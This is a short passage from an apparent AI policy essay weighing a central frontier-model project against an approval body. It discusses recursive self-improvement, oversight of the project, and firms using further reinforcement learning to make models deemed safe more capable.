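The design deals well with ordinary monopoly power but less well with recursive self-improvement. The project would keep its research agents, the systems most likely to build better successors, and, for at least a while, its best models. Someone would have to watch it as closely as a regulator would watch five companies. If it stopped sharing, the sellers would have no frontier model of their own, whereas under an approval body each company would keep the ability to train one.

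The companies could also keep racing after pre-training. Scher points to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which kept improving as OpenAI spent more computing power on reinforcement learning. If the companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they could turn a model the project had judged safe into a much more capable one. The project would have to limit and inspect their later training, which would make it both their only supplier and their regulator.
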